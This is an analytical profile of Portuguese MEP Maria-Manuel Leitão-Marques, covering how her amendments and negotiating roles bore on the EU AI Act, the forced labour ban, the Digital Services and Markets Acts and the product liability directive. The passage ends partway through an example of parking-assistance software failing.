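# Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques on the EU AI Act and digital consumer policy

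## Her career and the ways an MEP shapes a law

Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (born 23 August 1952) is a Portuguese jurist and Socialist politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. Before that, she ran Portugal's programme to reduce bureaucracy and modernise public services, first as a secretary of state and later as a minister. As a Member of the European Parliament (MEP), she worked mainly on EU single-market rules, including laws on consumer protection, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). The best known of these laws is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risk of their use.

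Other MEPs drafted the Parliament's position on the AI Act. Much of Leitão-Marques's record on digital policy consists of amendments she signed with colleagues. A joint signature shows that she supported an amendment, but not that she wrote it. Conclusions about her views therefore depend on how the Parliament makes law and what she could do at each stage.

### From Coimbra to the European Parliament

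Leitão-Marques was born in Quelimane, in what was then Portuguese Mozambique. She took a law degree at the University of Coimbra in 1975 and began teaching at its School of Economics the same year. In 1990 she received a doctorate in economics, in the field of economic law. She has been a professor at the school since 2003, according to *Curriculum Vitae* (Leitão Marques, 2025). Portuguese sources omit the hyphens that the Parliament uses in her name.

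Leitão-Marques worked on consumer protection long before she sat on a parliamentary committee responsible for it. In the late 1990s she coordinated a research project on consumer debt in Portugal, funded by the state's consumer institute, and she later published on how to regulate households that owe more than they can repay. From 2002 to 2005 she chaired the commission that monitored a code of good business practice between Portuguese industry and the large retailers. Her other main interest was competition and regulation, on which she wrote *A Mão Visível* ("The Visible Hand") with her husband, the jurist Vital Moreira. None of the selected publications in her CV, which date from 2003 to 2024, mentions AI in its title.

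She moved into government in 2005 as head of the office for public services reform. From May 2007 to June 2011 she was secretary of state for administrative modernisation under José Sócrates. Out of office, she advised on administrative simplification in Brazil and one-stop shops in Mozambique, and sat on a European Commission expert group on administrative burdens. In October 2015 she won a seat in the national parliament, and a month later António Costa made her Minister of the Presidency and of Administrative Modernisation, a post she held until February 2019. Besides the reform programme, the job included coordinating the government's legislative work, so she arrived in Brussels with some experience of how ministers handle a bill.

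In the European Parliament she belonged to the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group. Her committee posts were these:

- Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO): vice-chair.
- Committee on Legal Affairs: member from February 2022.
- Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality: substitute.
- Committee on Industry, Research and Energy: substitute.
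- Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA): substitute, September 2020 to March 2022.

Parltrack, an independent database that collects the Parliament's published records, gives her roles more exactly than her CV does. The CV lists her as a "member" of AIDA and of the women's rights and industry committees, and dates her time on legal affairs from 2021. A substitute can attend, speak and table amendments, but votes only in place of an absent full member from the same group. As a substitute on AIDA, she had even less formal power, because the committee prepared recommendations and had no bill to amend.

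According to her CV, she also sat on the Parliament's panel on science and technology and, from 2022 to 2024, led the Portuguese Socialist delegation. Both roles could have given her influence that would not appear in a list of amendments.

Since July 2024 her public posts have been advisory or academic. In June 2021, while she was still an MEP, the Portuguese government named her a trustee of A3ES, the agency that accredits the country's higher education. A3ES lists her again under government resolutions of January and November 2025, but not under one of June 2026. She is also an external member of the advisory committee of UNU-EGOV, the United Nations University's unit on electronic government, according to the university's *Maria Manuel Leitão Marques*. The committee oversees the unit's work programmes and budget plans, and the university's rector appoints its external members individually,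 according to UNU-EGOV's *Advisory Committee*.

### How a proposal becomes law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Parliament and the Council, where the ministers of the member states sit, must then both agree to the proposal. The Parliament sends the text to the committee responsible for the subject. One MEP becomes the rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf.

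The rapporteur first writes a draft report, essentially a list of changes to the Commission's text. Other MEPs can then table their own amendments, alone or jointly, until a deadline. On a contested file there can be thousands, many contradicting one another. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs go through them article by article and write compromise amendments, each replacing several of the originals. When the committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces fall without a vote. An MEP may therefore have tabled forty amendments and seen the substance of ten go into the compromises, without the committee voting on any of the forty.

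The committee's report next goes to the plenary, the full Parliament, which confirms it as a negotiating mandate, either by a vote or by letting the committee's decision stand. The Council settles its own position separately. Then come the trilogues, closed meetings in which negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, with the Commission at the table, work out a single text. The plenary votes on the result, the Council approves it, and the law appears in the EU's Official Journal. (A file can also go to a second or third reading, but most now end at the first.)

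A rapporteur has the most influence over this process. She chooses the starting text, proposes the compromises and speaks first for the Parliament in the trilogue. But she needs a majority at every vote, and she will lose one if she ignores the shadow rapporteurs. A shadow rapporteur can offer her group's votes in return for wording in a compromise, or refuse the compromise and try to defeat it. She also takes part in the trilogue. A co-signatory who holds neither post can propose a text and argue for it, but what happens to it then depends on the negotiators and the committee's vote.

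Committees that don't lead on a file can send the lead committee an opinion, with amendments limited to their own field. The rapporteur for an opinion does a smaller version of the lead rapporteur's job, drafting compromises and negotiating with the opinion's shadow rapporteurs, according to *Maria da Graça Carvalho*, the European Parliament's profile page for another Portuguese MEP. The lead committee can disregard most of the amendments in an opinion.

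An MEP's influence on a law depends as much on the procedure as on the post she holds. Parltrack's *2 Reports of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES* lists the two reports she wrote as rapporteur. One, for the legal affairs committee, was on the recognition of parenthood across EU borders. Hers is the only name on it, but the file fell under the consultation procedure, in which the Parliament gives its view and the Council decides. The other report has two names on it and had far more legal force.

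### The ban on products made with forced labour

In September 2022 the Commission proposed to bar goods made with forced labour from the EU market, with customs authorities enforcing the ban at the border. IMCO and the Committee on International Trade led the file jointly, and the committees on employment and on foreign affairs were associated with it, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on prohibiting products made with forced labour on the Union market*. Leitão-Marques was rapporteur for IMCO, and Samira Rafaela, a Dutch MEP from the liberal group Renew Europe, was her counterpart on the trade committee.

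The two set out their plans on 26 April 2023, starting with the burden of proof, which they wanted to shift from the authorities to companies. This change was "particularly dear" to Rafaela and to many S&D and Green members, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteurs outline their future report on regulation against forced labour*. A few months later, Agence Europe's *Maria Manuel Leitão Marques hopes that EU Council will make progress* reported that they were still looking for support for amendments that would make it easier to ban high-risk products.

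The report that the two committees adopted in October 2023 brought packaging, transport and distribution within the law's scope, according to the European Parliament's *Prohibiting products made with forced labour on the Union market*. It used the International Labour Organization's definition of forced labour as work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. It also reversed the burden of proof for goods from areas and sectors that the Commission would list as high-risk. Authorities would no longer have to prove forced labour for those goods, the trade publication Just Style explained.

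The Parliament endorsed this mandate in November, and the first trilogue took place on 30 January 2024, shortly after the Council had agreed its own position. EU Agenda (2024) reports that the negotiators hoped to finish before the Parliament's term ended, which left them very little time. They reached a deal in March, and the plenary adopted it on 23 April.

The final text dropped the committees' boldest change. As the European Parliament summarised it, authorities investigate a suspicion and take the product off the market if they prove forced labour. When deciding whether to open a case, they consider whether the area of origin has a high risk of state-imposed forced labour. The Commission investigates outside the EU and the member states within it, and the Commission keeps a database of the sectors and regions where states impose forced labour, according to an S&D statement that IEU Monitoring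 (2024) reproduced. The database resembles the risk list in the Parliament's version, but unlike that list, it doesn't relieve the authorities of having to prove their case. The Council formally approved the law in November 2024, four months after Leitão-Marques had left the Parliament, and it became Regulation (EU) 2024/3015. Member states have three years before they must start applying it.

After the final vote on the forced labour ban, Leitão-Marques said that "Europe cannot export its values while importing products made with forced labour", according to the European Parliament's *Products made with forced labour to be banned from EU single market*. In a signed article, *A regulation banning all products made with forced labor*, she called the ban a moral obligation. She argued that forced labour in the colonies was easy to hide a century ago, but that it persists today even though there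 is real-time information about everything.

These statements show that she wanted a ban and considered the result a success. They show much less about her view on the burden of proof. She campaigned for a report that reversed it, then welcomed a law that did not. This is equally consistent with her having strongly supported the reversal but lost the point in the trilogue, or having pushed for it as rapporteur because her group and her co-rapporteur wanted it. So even on the law where she had the most influence, the adopted text is an uncertain guide to her own preferences.

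### What the different kinds of evidence are worth

Parltrack's June 2024 snapshot credits Leitão-Marques with 5,552 amendments, 109 plenary speeches, 19 shadow reports and 2 reports. The amendments average about three for every day of her mandate, more than anyone could draft alone. Totals this high come from joint signatures, since an amendment signed by ten MEPs counts for all ten, and from the batches that a group's negotiators table together. Assistants and group advisers do much of the drafting, and interest groups often supply wording. The order of the names doesn't reliably identify who wrote an amendment.

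Amendments are the most plentiful evidence but the weakest guide to her personal opinions. They are more precise than speeches, though. An amendment deletes a particular exception or adds a particular duty, while a plenary speech usually lasts a minute or two and seldom discusses the wording of an article. The political groups also share out most of the speaking time, and someone who speaks for the S&D is partly there to give the group's position. Her speeches are still some evidence of her own views, because she chose to say those things in public and under her own name.

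The 19 shadow reports fall between the two. On those files she had to learn the detail, decide what to trade and answer to her group for the outcome. But most of the bargaining was private, and a compromise shows what she could accept for her group, which may differ from what she wanted. Her two reports would ordinarily be the best evidence of leadership. But neither is about AI or platform regulation, so they show how she handled a file and little about her digital policy.

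Her own words in speeches, signed articles, interviews and attributed statements are therefore the best evidence of what she thought. The files she negotiated as rapporteur or shadow rapporteur come next, and co-signed amendments come last. The order would be different for judging what changed the law, since one compromise amendment can matter more than many speeches. If she argued for something in a speech and also signed an amendment to the same effect, the amendment shows how she was prepared to see the idea written into law. An amendment on its own shows at most that she backed the proposal, along with everyone else who signed it.

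## Artificial intelligence: the special committee and the AI Act

Leitão-Marques was working on AI before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. In 2020 the Parliament had begun drafting several resolutions on what EU rules for AI should contain. Such resolutions have no legal force, but MEPs used them to work out positions on questions that the bill would later raise, such as bias and human control.

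### The resolutions before the law

She was shadow rapporteur for committee opinions on three of these resolutions, according to Parltrack's *9 Shadow opinions of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*. They concerned the ethics of AI, AI in education and AI for consumers.

The ethics resolution of 20 October 2020 was the most ambitious of the three because it included a draft regulation. The draft required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system at any time and regain control of it, if necessary by stopping it. It also required developers to make such systems transparent and keep them free of bias and discrimination. A few months earlier, Leitão-Marques had signed an amendment to a related text, which appears in Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2013(INI)*. The amendment made human dignity the final test for interpreting and applying any law on AI.

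The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* applied the same ideas to schools and the media. It called for teachers always to be able to correct an AI system's decisions, such as a pupil's final grade. It also called for safeguards against gender and cultural bias and for more transparency about the algorithms that recommend films and music.

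The record on the consumer resolution is much fuller. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists 77 amendments under her name across three committees. They include a warning that AI systems reproduce and magnify human biases, and a statement that women make up only 22% of AI professionals worldwide. She supported a right for anyone dealing with an automated system to have a person verify and correct its decision, and co-signed a call for companies and public bodies to document how they design and test algorithms. Another proposal was that consumers should choose how much targeted advertising they receive, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

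She also negotiated the digital gender gap report of November 2020 for the S&D, according to Parltrack's *19 Shadow reports of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*. That report was mainly about women's access to digital education, jobs and finance. The amendments on the consumer resolution link the two subjects on the grounds that teams with few women are more likely to build biased products. Maria da Graça Carvalho, a centre-right Portuguese MEP, was the women's rights committee's rapporteur on both files.

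### AIDA and the question of an AI agency

The Parliament created AIDA in June 2020 to study how AI would affect the EU's economy and society, compare the policies of other countries and recommend a long-term plan. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group. He presented the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* in November 2021.

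In paragraph 104 of his draft, he called for a well-resourced supervisory mechanism to ensure that AI law applied uniformly across the EU. He preferred a European AI board, bringing together national authorities and existing EU bodies, to what he described as a new and costly agency.

Amendment 826, which Leitão-Marques signed with four S&D colleagues, reversed this preference. According to the European Parliament's *Alterações 826* (2021), it described an agency as the most suitable, efficient and cost-effective option because applying AI law would take expertise from many disciplines. The agency would guide national authorities, review reports of AI incidents every year and give small companies tailored help. The disagreement was partly about money and partly about where the experts should work. A board depends on national authorities that may each have only a few AI specialists. An agency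 can hire its own, but Voss thought the cost unnecessary.

But amendment 826 doesn't establish what she wanted, because she signed five amendments about this supervisor and they are not all compatible. Three (826, 835 and 836) favour an agency, 833 calls for a board, and 832 deletes Voss's preference and leaves the choice open. MEPs often sign alternatives as fallbacks or because a colleague asks.

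Amendment 835 would have let an agency approve or reject the use of algorithms in sensitive fields such as private healthcare. Its explanation of the procedure refers to the similar process "we" proposed for the public sector, without identifying who "we" are. The passage evidently came from another document and was not adapted.

The Parliament adopted the AIDA resolution in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The choice between a board and an agency was left to the AI Act, where the agency idea came up again. In March 2022, Leitão-Marques co-signed amendments in the legal affairs committee to replace the Commission's proposed board with a "European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence". The agency would have had an elected chair and its own secretariat, and people could have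 turned to it if their national authority failed to enforce their rights.

The Parliament's 2023 position partly did this by proposing an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The final law has a board of member states' representatives, as the Commission had proposed, and an AI Office inside the Commission. This arrangement is closer to Voss's preference than to amendment 826, although the Commission's office employs its own technical specialists.

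### Her part in the AI Act

The lead committees on the AI Act were IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei (S&D, Italy) and Dragoş Tudorache (Renew Europe, Romania). Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* does not list Leitão-Marques as a rapporteur or shadow rapporteur, but it lists one speech and 353 amendments under her name. Some of these amendments went to the legal affairs committee, which was writing an opinion, and the rest went to the two lead committees in June 2022. MEPs tabled more than 3,000 amendments in the lead committees alone.

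Amendment 790 is typical. It would have added "principles applicable to all AI systems" to Article 1 of the Commission's proposal, which listed what the regulation would contain, such as prohibitions and requirements for high-risk systems. This would have changed nothing on its own, but it prepared the way for amendment 1143, a new Article 4a that would have imposed duties of fairness, accountability, transparency, security and social benefit on everyone who makes or uses AI, whatever the risk. That was a real departure from the Commission's approach, which left most low-risk systems almost free of obligations.

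Thirteen S&D members signed amendment 790. The European Parliament's *Draft voting list on the Draft Report* (2023), dated three days before the committee vote, shows that it would fall, along with well over a hundred others, if compromise amendment 6 passed. That compromise rewrote Articles 1 and 2 and the related recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles). The committees adopted their report on 11 May 2023 with a rewritten Article 1, so they never voted on amendment 790 separately.

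The idea behind it survived in the Parliament's position, which included an Article 4a with six general principles. The negotiators removed the article in the trilogue, and the final law mentions ethical principles only in a recital, as something that companies may follow voluntarily. Amendment 780, which had almost the same signatories, also fell. It would have given the law the purpose of ensuring a high level of protection from the "harmful effects" of AI while promoting innovation, and Article 1 of the AI Act now contains very similar wording.

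### Biometric systems and the police

The most heated argument was about remote biometric identification, which usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The Commission proposed to ban the police from using it in real time in public places, with three exceptions. The police could use it to search for crime victims and missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or other imminent threat to life, and to look for people suspected of serious crimes. Each country would decide whether to allow these uses.

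Leitão-Marques co-signed amendment 491, which deleted the recital explaining that national choice. The deletion fits with a full ban, because without exceptions there is nothing for a country to choose. But Parltrack lists no amendment under her name to the clause that contains the ban and its exceptions, so the evidence that she supported a full ban is indirect. Her signature is more explicit on related technologies. She supported bans on:

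- systems that sort people by characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, sexual orientation or disability (amendment 1380);
- lie detectors and emotion recognition (amendment 1395);
- predictions of who will offend, or where, from profiles or past behaviour (amendment 1222).

Before the plenary vote of June 2023, the EPP tried to restore the police exceptions, which the committees had removed. According to the European Parliament's record of the debate, Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, argued that police should be able to use facial recognition to find missing children, prevent terrorism and arrest people suspected of offences carrying at least three years in prison. Several of his colleagues stressed that a court would have to authorise each use. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish S&D member who chaired LIBE, replied in effect that the law had to comply with the EU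 Charter of Fundamental Rights. He defended the bans on predictive policing and on indiscriminate biometric recognition before anyone has committed a crime.

The EPP wanted searches for particular people, while López Aguilar objected to scanning everybody. But a camera can find one missing child in a station only by scanning the face of everyone who walks past. A court order limits whom the police look for and for how long, but does little to protect the thousands of others whose faces the system checks. This is a good argument against the exceptions, though it doesn't show that the intrusion always outweighs the value of finding the child.

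The Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and adopted a complete ban on real-time use in public places. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) also sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the Council, where governments wanted their police to keep the option of using the technology. The final law restores the exceptions. It limits searches for suspects to a list of crimes punishable by at least four years in prison and requires authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Each member state again decides whether to allow the exceptions, a rule that amendment 491 would have removed from the recitals.

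The result was mixed for the other technologies. The law bans biometric sorting by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, but not by disability or migration status. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border authorities may still use it under the high-risk rules. Predicting whether a person will commit a crime is illegal only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Predicting where crime will happen, which amendment 1222 also covered, remains legal.

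### Rights for people affected by AI

The Commission's proposal put most duties on the companies that build high-risk systems and gave almost no rights to the people those systems are used on. Leitão-Marques signed several amendments meant to change this.

Under Amendment 666, anyone using a high-risk system would first have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The reason given was that a developer can't foresee every risk, while the organisation using the system knows whom it will affect. The user would also have to write a plan to reduce the risks, notify the authorities and involve representatives of the people concerned. The Parliament's position included such a duty for nearly all high-risk uses. The most obvious objection was the extra paperwork, because many of these organisations already had to carry out data protection assessments.

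The law keeps the assessment but applies it to far fewer organisations. Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants usually doesn't have to do one. Organisations can build on an existing data protection assessment, and they don't have to involve the people affected. The law keeps more of amendment 666's reasoning than of its scope, and recital 93 repeats almost word for word the amendment's statement that users "play a critical role in ensuring that fundamental rights are protected".

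In the legal affairs committee, Leitão-Marques supported amendments on redress that would have let people complain to a national authority. The authority would have had to give a first response within three months and a decision within six. If it missed these deadlines, the complainant could have gone to court. A non-profit organisation could also have complained on someone's behalf. The Parliament adopted a right to complain and a right to go to court, but the final law keeps only the right to complain. It sets no deadline for an answer, and anyone who wants to challenge an authority's inaction has to rely on other EU or national law.

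Consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, as amendment 887 in that package proposed. People also have a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. Amendment 1153 would have gone further by making the explanation automatic, including in it the personal data behind the decision, and banning closed, proprietary systems for police and courts.

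Her background in consumer law is easiest to recognise in amendment 1157, on manipulation, though a dozen colleagues may have had as much to do with it. The Commission proposed to ban AI that uses subliminal techniques to cause physical or psychological harm. This would have missed most commercial manipulation, which people can usually perceive and which mostly costs them money. The amendment borrowed a test from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It asked whether a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done, and it counted economic harm. The final law uses the same test, although the harm must be significant, and a recital says that this can include harm to financial interests. (She also signed amendment 1173, which would have banned subliminal techniques outright, with no need to show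 harm.)

Her amendments match the law most closely on a less prominent subject, AI literacy. Amendment 505 required organisations that develop or use AI to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy of their staff". They had to consider employees' knowledge and experience, the setting in which they would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulamento (UE) 2024/1689 do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2024) contains the same duty, with nearly all the same elements in the same order. It applies to every kind of AI system, so it is one of the few parts of the law that reach beyond the high-risk category, which was the aim of amendment 790.

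### The 2026 revision

Leitão-Marques had left the Parliament more than a year before the Commission proposed, in November 2025, to simplify the AI Act. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed to delay the rules until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The delay would also cover the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission also wanted to remove companies' duty on AI literacy and have itself and the member states encourage training instead.

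The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs accepted a delay so that guidance and standards would be ready, but insisted on fixed dates. They also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make fake nude images of real people. In the recitals of the amending regulation that followed, the Parliament and the Council of the European Union describe the changes as targeted and say they do not lower the level of protection.

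A delay keeps a right in law but postpones when anyone can use it. This matters more for the impact assessment than it would for a ban, because organisations are supposed to do the assessment before they start using a system. Those that introduce a system during the extra months can do so without an assessment. The delay did not affect the original bans on manipulation and biometric sorting, which had applied since February 2025.

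### What she said about AI

Leitão-Marques spoke in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, the day before the vote. She spoke during "catch the eye", when MEPs without an allotted slot can ask to speak, rather than in the S&D's speaking time.

She began with the benefits of AI for public policy, describing projects that she said were under development in Portugal. These could detect patterns of addiction in online gambling, predict how many people would arrive at hospital emergency departments, help prevent school failure and improve the management of EU funds. As examples of harm, she gave an insurer that refuses someone cover because of their neighbourhood and a smart toy that puts a child in danger. She praised the law for balancing risk prevention with innovation, and hoped it would be flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

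The speech sounds more like the former minister for administrative modernisation than the co-signatory of a long list of bans. She didn't mention facial recognition or the police, although these had dominated the debate. In March 2022 she had also signed an amendment that welcomed AI as a way to improve law-making and make legislation easier to understand, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/2166(INI)*. Her two examples of harm involve ordinary consumers, and the law deals with them unevenly. The Act classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI used for home insurance, where a neighbourhood probably matters most.

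In the speech she did not mention general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. But amendments under her name addressed it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In March 2022 she supported requiring developers of general-purpose systems to register them and to give the organisations using them enough information to comply with the law. In June she co-signed amendment 601, which would have classed as high-risk any AI that writes complex texts, such as news articles, from limited human input. The final law instead set separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

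Leitão-Marques also did not mention extreme risks in her speech, though others in the debate did. Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, warned of losing control over civilisation, and Barry Andrews, an Irish member of Renew Europe, cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat. Leitão-Marques had signed an amendment to the consumer resolution asking the Commission to consider a precautionary approach to "high level or potentially irreversible risks". The amendment was about how to classify sectors by risk and did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

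## Online platforms and consumer protection

In December 2020, four months before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed two laws on online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and platforms' duties to their users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers how the largest platforms treat competitors and the businesses that depend on them. Leitão-Marques did not lead work on either law and had more influence on consumer law, where she negotiated several proposals for the S&D, including new rules on who pays when software causes harm.

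### Two laws for platforms

The DSA's duties depend on the type and size of the service, as Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026) explains. Any company that hosts content must let people report illegal material and give reasons when it removes something. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also handle complaints, label advertisements and collect the details of traders who sell through them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks from their services every year and act to reduce them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

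The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, which control services that other businesses need to reach their customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a competitor's. It must let people install rival app stores, and it needs their consent to combine personal data from its different services. The Parliament adopted its position on the DMA by 642 votes to 8, with 46 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act*.

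Leitão-Marques had a modest formal role on the DSA, as shadow rapporteur for the women's rights committee's opinion, which the Polish conservative Jadwiga Wiśniewska drafted. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/0361(COD)* also lists 182 amendments under her name, in at least five committees. She spoke in the plenary debate on the DMA in December 2021 and in the joint debate on both laws in July 2022, according to Parltrack's *109 Plenary speeches of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES*.

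Some of her DSA amendments were about competition. Amendment 515 would have required the largest platforms to accept rival app stores, and it used the DMA's term "gatekeeper". Amendment 1809 would have required them to open their core services to other platforms, so that a user of one social network could, for example, reach friends on another. The DMA contains the rule on app stores, but it requires this kind of connection only between messaging services.

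### Online abuse of women

In the women's rights committee, Leitão-Marques supported a legal definition of gender-based online violence that also covered attacks on LGBTI people. One amendment cited a 2014 survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that one in ten women aged 15 or over had experienced online harassment. Other amendments would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk of online violence, and would have asked people reporting content to provide anonymous data on their gender and age.

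The most demanding proposal, Amendment 95, gave hosting companies 24 hours to remove illegal content that could seriously harm public security, public health or consumers' safety, among other things, and seven days to remove other illegal content. A recital gave "revenge porn" as an example of content subject to the 24-hour deadline. Leitão-Marques had signed a recital in IMCO a week earlier with the same deadlines but without that example, so the women's rights committee's version probably adapted a text already circulating in the group.

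Victims have a good case for a removal deadline, because intimate images spread quickly and are almost impossible to recall. But a company that risks a penalty for acting late will tend to delete anything doubtful. Some cases also depend on whether the person in the picture consented, which a moderator can't always establish in a day.

The adopted DSA sets no fixed deadline for dealing with illegal content, but platforms must act "expeditiously" once they know about it. The largest platforms must also assess risks, including gender-based violence, and consider faster removal of cyber violence as one way to reduce them. Kirsty Park, who co-wrote a study of social media for the women's rights committee, saw these assessments as a way to improve matters, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament study calls for analysis of effects of DSA*. She attributed the harm partly to platforms'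 design and governance, which removing individual posts does not change.

### Sellers on online marketplaces

A consumer who buys a dangerous charger through a marketplace may find that the seller has given a false address or has no presence in the EU. The Commission proposed that marketplaces collect sellers' contact details and make reasonable efforts to verify them. Amendment 447 would have added regular, random checks that the details were still correct. Another amendment would have deleted the seller's own declaration that its goods comply with EU law, which a dishonest seller could easily sign.

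The DSA keeps the declaration. It also requires marketplaces to make best efforts to assess sellers' details before letting them trade, and to check at random whether official databases list the goods as illegal. The continuing checks therefore cover products, whereas under amendment 447 they covered sellers' details.

Amendment 777 went much further. A marketplace that neglected its duties would have lost its exemption from liability for what others sell through it. It would also have lost the exemption for illegal goods from outside the EU if nobody inside the EU answered for their safety. The final law left the exemption largely as the Commission had proposed it. A marketplace can lose it under consumer law if it makes buyers think that it is the seller or controls the seller. Users can also claim compensation for damage that a platform causes by breaching the DSA, a right that resembles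 another part of amendment 777.

National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of these rules. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024, but Portugal's implementing law dates only from April 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Services Regulation in Portugal* (2026). The law makes the communications regulator, ANACOM, the main authority and lets it investigate and impose fines.

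### Targeted advertising

The amendments she signed on targeted advertising contradict one another. In the women's rights committee, amendment 113 would have allowed it only with the user's consent. In the internal market committee (IMCO), amendment 746 would have banned it and left only contextual advertising, such as a car advertisement on a website about cars. In the industry committee, she supported letting users opt out of micro-targeted tracking and, in the next amendment, requiring users to opt in before a platform could use data about their behaviour.

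Nearly identical bans appear under her name in LIBE and the legal affairs committee, although she never sat on LIBE and had not yet joined legal affairs. She had probably joined a campaign that colleagues were running across the committees. The consent version comes from the committee where she was negotiating for her group. It also fits the earlier proposal in the resolution on AI for consumers that people should set their own level of targeted advertising. Consent is therefore the better guess at what she herself preferred, but the evidence is weak.

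Advertisers and platforms opposed a ban on targeted advertising, arguing that small businesses depend on targeting because they can't afford to advertise to everyone. According to a recital that Leitão-Marques co-signed in IMCO, a ban would help smaller platforms compete, because they can't match the data held by the largest ones. Both could be true, since a ban could hurt small shops that buy advertising while helping small platforms that sell it.

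The DSA bans profiled advertising to minors and advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Other targeting remains legal under data protection law. The DMA's consent rule further limits gatekeepers. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under it for offering users a choice between paying and letting the company combine their data.

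### Who pays when software fails

A 1985 directive made manufacturers liable for defective products even when they had not been careless, but the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is manageable with a leaking washing machine but harder with software, because the consumer rarely has access to the code or the data. It was also unclear whether the directive covered software at all. One of Leitão-Marques's amendments quotes a 2018 Commission report in which problems with proving the defect or the link accounted for 53% of rejected claims.

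The Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022. Leitão-Marques negotiated it for the S&D in the legal affairs committee, and her German colleague René Repasi did so in IMCO. One dispute was over whether to exempt standalone software. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wanted to exempt it, along with "new innovative software", to avoid hampering innovation, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)*. The S&D Group replied in *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age* that it made no sense to compensate someone for a faulty smart fire alarm but not for a faulty computer program. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, covers software whether or not it is built into another product.

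The burden of proof was harder to settle. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists Amendments 356 and 357, which would have required the consumer to prove only the damage. The court would then have presumed the defect and the causal link unless the manufacturer disproved them. Amendment 354, also under her name, was milder and would have required the consumer to first establish facts that pointed to a defect.

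In October 2023, the committees rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof and adopted an easier standard for complex cases, by 33 votes to 2. Leitão-Marques called the result "a major win". Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* connects this remark to safeguards for confidential evidence. The S&D's text places it right after her explanation of the burden of proof. The S&D's context is more plausible, since she had signed an amendment letting courts order the disclosure of confidential material. As with the forced labour ban, she welcomed a compromise well short of the reversal she had supported.

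CCIA Europe (2023), which represents computer and communications firms, regretted that the committees went into negotiations without a vote of the full Parliament. It asked for changes to the rules on evidence and proof, and for more safeguards for developers on updates and exemptions. Leitão-Marques answered that an average consumer can't be expected to know as much as an IT specialist. The final directive makes some concessions to developers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lets a small company that supplies a software component agree with the manufacturer that it won't have to reimburse the manufacturer for compensation.

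The plenary adopted the directive by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones.

### A parking accident under the new rules

Leitão-Marques illustrated the rules with the example of parking-assistance software that malfunctions and steers a car into the driver's garden wall. The driver breaks a wrist, the wall collapses and the car needs repairs.

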